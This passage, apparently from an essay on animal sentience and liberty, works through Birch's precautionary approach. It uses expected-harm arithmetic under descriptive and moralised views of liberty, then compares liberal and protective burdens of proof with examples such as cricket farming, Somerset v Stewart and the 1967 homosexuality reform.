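Birch doesn't think people can agree on precise probabilities for sentience, so he doesn't decide cases by arithmetic. Still, an invented case shows how the seriousness of mistakes interacts with the dispute about liberty. Suppose a certain being has a 0.1 chance of mattering morally. If it does matter, some practice will do it harm of 100 and so will be wrong. A fully effective ban would take away liberty worth *L*, in the same units.

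Allowing the practice has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10. On a descriptive view of liberty, the ban causes a loss of liberty of size *L* whether or not the being matters, so we should forbid the practice if 10 is greater than *L*. On a moralised view, the ban takes away liberty only if it is a mistake, because nobody loses liberty when a ban stops a real wrong. The probability of a mistake is 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.9*L*, and we should forbid the practice if 10 is greater than that.

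| *L* | Expected harm if allowed | Cost of ban, descriptive | Cost of ban, moralised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | Both forbid |
| 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.45 | Descriptive allows, moralised forbids |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 18 | Both allow |

The two views differ only when *L* is between 10 and about 11.1, so for most values of *L* nobody needs to settle what liberty is. But the range is this narrow partly because the being probably doesn't matter. If *p* is the chance that it does and *H* is the harm, the practice should be forbidden on the descriptive view when *L* is below *pH*, and on the moralised view when *L* is below *pH* ÷ (1 − *p*). With *H* at 100, these limits are 50 and 100 when *p* is 0.5, and 90 and 900 when *p* is 0.9. As the being becomes more likely to matter, whether a wrongdoer's lost liberty counts changes the verdict over a wider range of *L*.

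Both views can also support contraction. Suppose *L* is 5 and the practice is already illegal, and that good new research reduces the chance that the being matters from 0.1 to 0.04. The expected harm from the practice falls to 4. The expected loss from the ban is now 5 on the descriptive view and 4.8 on the moralised one, so both favour lifting it. Anyone who supports a ban because of the balance of expected losses has no reason to keep it after the balance has changed, unless changing the law would itself cause losses or the research came from the industry that wants the ban lifted. Birch accepts this and wants panels to revisit their decisions periodically and whenever important evidence appears. He lets them break with precedent if they can justify it.

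Another weakness of the arithmetic is that a large enough harm can justify almost any ban. If there is one chance in ten thousand that bacteria matter, and disinfecting a hospital would do them 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units. Birch avoids such conclusions by requiring evidence of a realistic possibility before he considers precautions. He doesn't say exactly how probable that is, but he rejects a scale used by British officials, on which a "realistic possibility" begins at 40 per cent. People who set different thresholds will protect different beings, and most won't be able to give a precise reason for their choice.

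### Who has to prove what

A defender of the asymmetry may give up an absolute ban on lifting prohibitions and settle for a burden of proof. A protection would then stand unless someone could show that it was mistaken. Legislators could repeal laws against witchcraft or lending at interest, but they would have to make a strong case first.

Liberals usually put the burden of justification on those who would restrict liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) quotes Mill's view that the burden lies with "those who are against liberty", and Bentham had put it there too. According to the encyclopedia, Gerald Gaus made this into a Fundamental Liberal Principle, that freedom is basic and whoever would limit it has to justify doing so. Feinberg also began from a general presumption against coercion. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he applied it to sex between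 consenting adults in private, which has no essential connection with harm to society.

This default can be overturned too. *Liberty, Presumption of* says a challenger can succeed by pointing to a rule against the act, or by showing that the act is likely enough to do significant harm to "another person or persons". On that wording, a challenger who wants to protect animals could fail even with excellent evidence that they suffer.

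Suppose a company wants to farm crickets, and both defaults take evidence about animals into account. Under the protective default, the company has to show that the chance that crickets can suffer is below 5 per cent, while under the liberal default, its opponents have to show that the chance is above 50 per cent.

| Chance that crickets can suffer | Protective default | Liberal default |
|---|---|---|
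| 2% | Allow | Allow |
| 30% | Forbid | Allow |
| 80% | Forbid | Forbid |

The default decides the outcome only when the evidence is weak, as it is at the start of most disputes about new kinds of beings. The two sides could agree completely about crickets and still disagree about the farm, because one considers cricket suffering the worse risk and the other considers unjustified coercion worse.

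In *Precautionary Principle*, an earlier paper on animal sentience, Birch proposed a position between the two. He kept the burden of proof on those who want protection but made it easy to meet. Good experimental evidence of a single credible sign of sentience in one species would be enough to bring its whole order under animal welfare law, so one careful study of a shore crab could help protect lobsters and prawns.

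A legislature might also follow both defaults, using the liberal one for new prohibitions and the protective one for existing protections. It would then need strong evidence either to ban cricket farming or to lift an existing ban. Many cautious people do something similar, and one advantage is that farmers and campaigners both know what to expect. But if the chance that crickets suffer is 30 per cent, a country that already bans the farms will keep its ban while its neighbour goes on allowing them. Like the two villages with the church bell, the two countries will have different laws only because of what happened first.

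How strongly a liberal should resist a new ban may also depend on the liberty at stake. An essay from Liberty Fund (2018) expresses doubt that liberty in general is the default in any society, though some societies have strong presumptions in favour of particular liberties. Few people think the freedom to farm crickets needs as much protection as freedom of worship. If the default in favour of liberty varied in this way, it would conflict with the protective default less often, but someone would first have to rank the liberties.

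The two defaults also don't always conflict. In *Somerset v Stewart*, where a master had tried to ship an enslaved man to Jamaica, a judge who favoured liberty and a judge who favoured protection would both have required the master to justify himself. Slavery took away the enslaved man's liberty as well as his safety, so only a presumption in favour of the *master's* liberty would have helped the master. The defaults conflict most clearly over beings such as crickets and embryos, which can use few liberties, if any.

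The two defaults also conflict over the criminal ban on homosexuality. In 1967 the liberal default required the ban's supporters to show that it prevented some harm, which they had great difficulty doing. The protective default would have required reformers to show that the ban protected nobody. Devlin had argued that it protected society's shared morality, and it is very hard to prove that a society won't slowly weaken without such a ban. If Parliament had waited for that proof, men might have gone on being arrested for years.

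A protective default can conflict with itself in the case of pregnancy. Like the rule that claims may never shrink, it favours either the woman or the fetus, depending on which the state protected first, unless somebody can show that this protection was a mistake. If legislators instead give the benefit of the doubt to anyone who might suffer a serious wrong, they have to give it to both the woman and the fetus, and they still have to choose between them.
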